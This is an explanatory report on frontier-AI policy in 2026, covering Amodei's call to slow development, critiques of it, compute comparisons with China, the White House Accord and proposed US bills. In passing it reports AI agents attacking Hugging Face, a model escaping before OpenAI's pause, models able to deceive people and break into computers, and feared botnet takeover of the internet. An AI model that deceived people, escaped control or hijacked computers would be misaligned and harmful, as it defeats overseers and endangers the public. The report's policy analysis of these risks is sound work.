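Cooperation on these terms also makes the government dependent on AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A minister who wants to regulate those companies will know that they could provide two-thirds of the lab's support. The Lords committee warned of a related danger, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

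The EU's influence comes from the size of its market. Companies that dislike the AI Act still signed its code of practice because leaving the EU market would have cost them too much. Britain, with about 70 million people, has less influence, so the argument for light rules is stronger there than in the EU, but it doesn't justify having no rules. California has fewer people than Britain and has regulated frontier developers since January 2026, though it helps that most of them are based there. Britain could also copy duties that the EU already imposes. A company that already writes a safety report for the EU's AI Office would have little reason to leave the British market because it had to send the British government a copy.

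The Manchester Compact will show how much Britain's influence can achieve. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish proposals for technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments accepted the institute's tests as a common standard, they could check one another's developers without relying on trust. However, the four principles include no penalty for countries or companies that ignore them.

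## The September 2026 call to slow development

Burnham's warning of November 30 came eleven weeks after the heads of four leading AI companies called for slower development. On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing accidents and misuse can keep up. He did not want them to stop training models.

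### Amodei's reasons and his plan

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason for slowing development was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, but he thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

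Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, and researchers could have learned little about those dangers during it. Today's models do both, so researchers can study the dangers directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

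His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
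3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether the other side complies.

Evaluators come first, even though they don't slow a company down, because nobody would trust a competitor's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

Amodei acknowledged that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. If they gave up more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is a serious difficulty for his plan, because he wanted an extra year or two but puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A twelve-month lead would cover only the shortest delay he wanted, and using all of it would leave the United States with no lead. Any further delay would require an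 agreement with China or measures that hold Chinese developers back. Amodei supports tighter chip controls for this reason.

The other companies responded the same day. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed soon after noon and promised, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the four companies as setting aside years of feuds within nine hours. But a short post is easy to write, and none of these three committed a company to a particular speed.

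### Why each company fears slowing down alone

Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company secondhand as saying, "It would change who the front-runner is." American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that paused for that long could fall from first place to last.

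An agreement to slow down together would remove that fear, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models looks much like that. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and rejected its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Companies face less legal risk when each announces its own policy, or when they agree only on how to test a model. Amodei was probably referring to this problem when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

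Investors also give AI developers a reason to keep going. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of AI spending over five years. Frontier developers must profit from that investment while keeping their customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Martin points out that AI investment may make up as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy. That also gives politicians a reason to dislike the idea.

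OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, but they made different choices. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was a real concession, but a smaller one than it sounds, because private investors also want growth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

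Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering. In the prospectus, the company described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The offering raised $81 billion in November, more than any other on record.

### The case against

President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that he would not slow the technology down. He had given the same reason in May for cancelling the signing of his executive order on frontier models, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, spent September 12 promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. A columnist also sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown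 plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

This objection is stronger if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. When AI does much of the research, a better model speeds up work on its successor, so a small lead can grow on its own. A country that gave up its lead might then fall further behind every month. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Chinese developers had slowed down. China's foreign ministry called the American warnings fearmongering that same month.

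Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The second question is harder for Trump and Sacks to answer, because self-improvement fast enough to make a short delay fatal would also give developers very little time to notice that something had gone wrong.

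Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. He meant that large companies ask for rules to hold back smaller ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had said much the same about Amodei's June essay, objecting that a man with so much money in the AI race was asking for rules that would bind his competitors.

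The charge has substance, since Anthropic already pays for much of what it wants the law to require. It was also ahead in September, and would stay ahead if every company slowed down equally. But the effect depends on how a law slows companies down. A rule that holds back models above a certain level of ability applies to the leader first, and a follower below that level can keep catching up. Amodei later said he preferred this kind of rule.

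In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside employees with the same skills, study the same data and probably earn much less, since even junior staff there are paid around $400,000. Sooner or later, many evaluators would apply for jobs at the company. If evaluators were instead paid as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company's fraud came to light in 2001. He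 also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory at other companies. The Enron comparison is apt, but the law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, so making evaluators compulsory may not be enough. Nobody was effectively checking Enron's auditors, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to check auditors. If evaluators are to resemble bank supervisors, someone outside the industry will have to choose them, pay them and inspect their work.

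Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely. He wants them to stop using their computing power to improve models, which would slow development much more than anything Amodei has suggested.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The most detailed reply to the argument about China comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks how much national power the US would lose by doing so. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its computing power, while continuing to use existing models.

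Parrack argues that the American lead in research amounts to only a few months, but that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, an advantage that would take China years to overcome. Call China's total 1 unit and the American total 9, and suppose that China puts half of its computing power into research:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 1 | 9 |
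| Research, if the United States only matches China | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left for running models | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The United States would then have 17 times as much computing power left as China for running models in businesses and the armed forces, assuming it needs to match China's research only once. The conclusion would still hold if four competing American companies each matched the whole Chinese effort, because they would use 2 units and leave 7, which is 14 times as much as China would have left.

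Computing power also makes research faster, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. These two numbers imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power:

$$\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9$$

On that assumption, an American company that used twice as much computing power for research as its Chinese counterpart would still work about 1.4 times as fast. It would have 43 percent of its computing power left for safety, security and customers.

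Slowing down may set companies back less than the calculation suggests. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these. Slowing down also gives companies time to improve their security. Parrack argues that if China can steal a model's weights, it can erase most of the American lead overnight, however fast American companies move.

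Parrack considers three ways the argument might fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while American companies remain divided. If China had three equally large developers and merged them, the American company's computing advantage would fall from 3.5 times to less than 1.2 times, and it would do research only about 8 percent faster.

Export controls might also fail. If Chinese developers doubled their computing power, the advantage would halve to 1.75 times, and American research would be about 1.3 times as fast. The Trump administration's decision to allow sales of the H200 makes this a practical concern.

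The remaining danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident, because nobody knows exactly how large it is. Suppose officials believe the lead is eight months and slow development by six months, but the lead is really four. China would be two months ahead. If American companies could still do research 1.9 times as fast, they would catch up in a little over two months. But Parrack assumes equally good models when estimating that speed, and a country that had fallen behind would have worse AI to do research with, so it could rely less on catching up as AI did more of the research.

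The nine-to-one advantage is therefore not a guarantee, but it does answer the claim that any slowdown means losing the race to China. The argument is less convincing on security. Parrack expects nine times as many AI workers to let the United States field several defenders against every Chinese attacker, but an attacker needs to find only one way in, and a more capable model may find flaws that any number of weaker ones miss.

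The calculation also concerns countries, so it does little to address the fear of acting alone, which is mostly about rival companies. If Anthropic slowed down alone, Google could overtake it however much computing power America has. Parrack's argument does give the government a reason to slow all American developers together, which Amodei said would need government support.

### The White House Accord

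The government chose something milder. On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

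1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computers without anyone intending it.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
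4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Unlike the June executive order, the accord also covers models still in training. The fourth layer might have helped the two OpenAI employees whose warnings executives set aside, if their concerns had reached the committee.

But the accord does not limit the speed of development and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The auditors report to each company's board, so the public may never learn what they find. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's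 leadership.

The promise could still gain some legal force. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that signed the accord and then ignored it could face a similar accusation.

### From a voluntary plan to proposed laws

By November Amodei wanted much more than the accord offered. His second essay, published on the same day as Burnham's warning, proposes five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, sets out:

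- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models, and the government can block a training run as well as a release.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- Developers wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.
- An agency holds back models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

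Parekh thinks the power to block training, combined with the last principle, comes close to a licence to train. Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules in most areas. He also says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These proposals address much of Karpf's objection, because the government would back the evaluators.

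In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities. He now prefers limits based on models' abilities because they reward companies for making models safer. But abilities are much harder to measure than computing power. Anthropic withdrew its own promise to hold back dangerous models partly because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A law that applied to every developer would remove the fear of losing to a rival, but the tests would be just as ambiguous.

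Altman and Brockman published their own essay within hours. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh notes that they specify no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

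| Proposal | Where it differs |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

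The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what Amodei asked for. Its liability rule would also protect bystanders such as Hugging Face. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. The danger Amodei described in September could arrive earlier, between March and September 2027. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to enact the bill they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

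### What had changed by December

Embedded evaluation moved faster than any other part of the September plan. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies chose their own evaluators, the arrangement Karpf warned about.

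Progress with China has been more modest. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. It may lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on nuclear tests above ground that August, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

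Anthropic made the most specific commitments, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

| What Anthropic announced | What it slows |
|---|---|
| It moved the first stage of training its next models from November to January, and will wait longer if safety work is not far enough along | Development, by at least six weeks |
| It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to improve later ones | Self-improvement, briefly |
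| It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Sales and public access |
| It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including senior leaders of its capabilities teams | Development, by an unknown amount |

The training delay is the clearest change in speed. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, came just after a model had escaped. The delay is six weeks, a large part of a lead that may last only a few months.

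The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has accelerated. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If that pace continued for a year and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still achieve about 1.8 times as much as it would have at the old pace. The delay's actual effect is smaller, because other research continues during it.

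The 14-day wait would have little effect at its present length. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 90 days, each one would be unavailable for research for about 16 percent of the time before its successor arrived, and staff could use the previous model meanwhile. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is at least 46 days longer. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment that may grow longer, which is also a sensible reason to start small, but competition is the obvious explanation for much of the difference.

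Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that any delay will drive them away. They may have decided that six weeks would do little harm, or that a law like the one Amodei proposed would suit Anthropic.

The competition had not visibly slowed. On November 29, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay in September, but Google was now advertising the process that Amodei had wanted companies to slow down.
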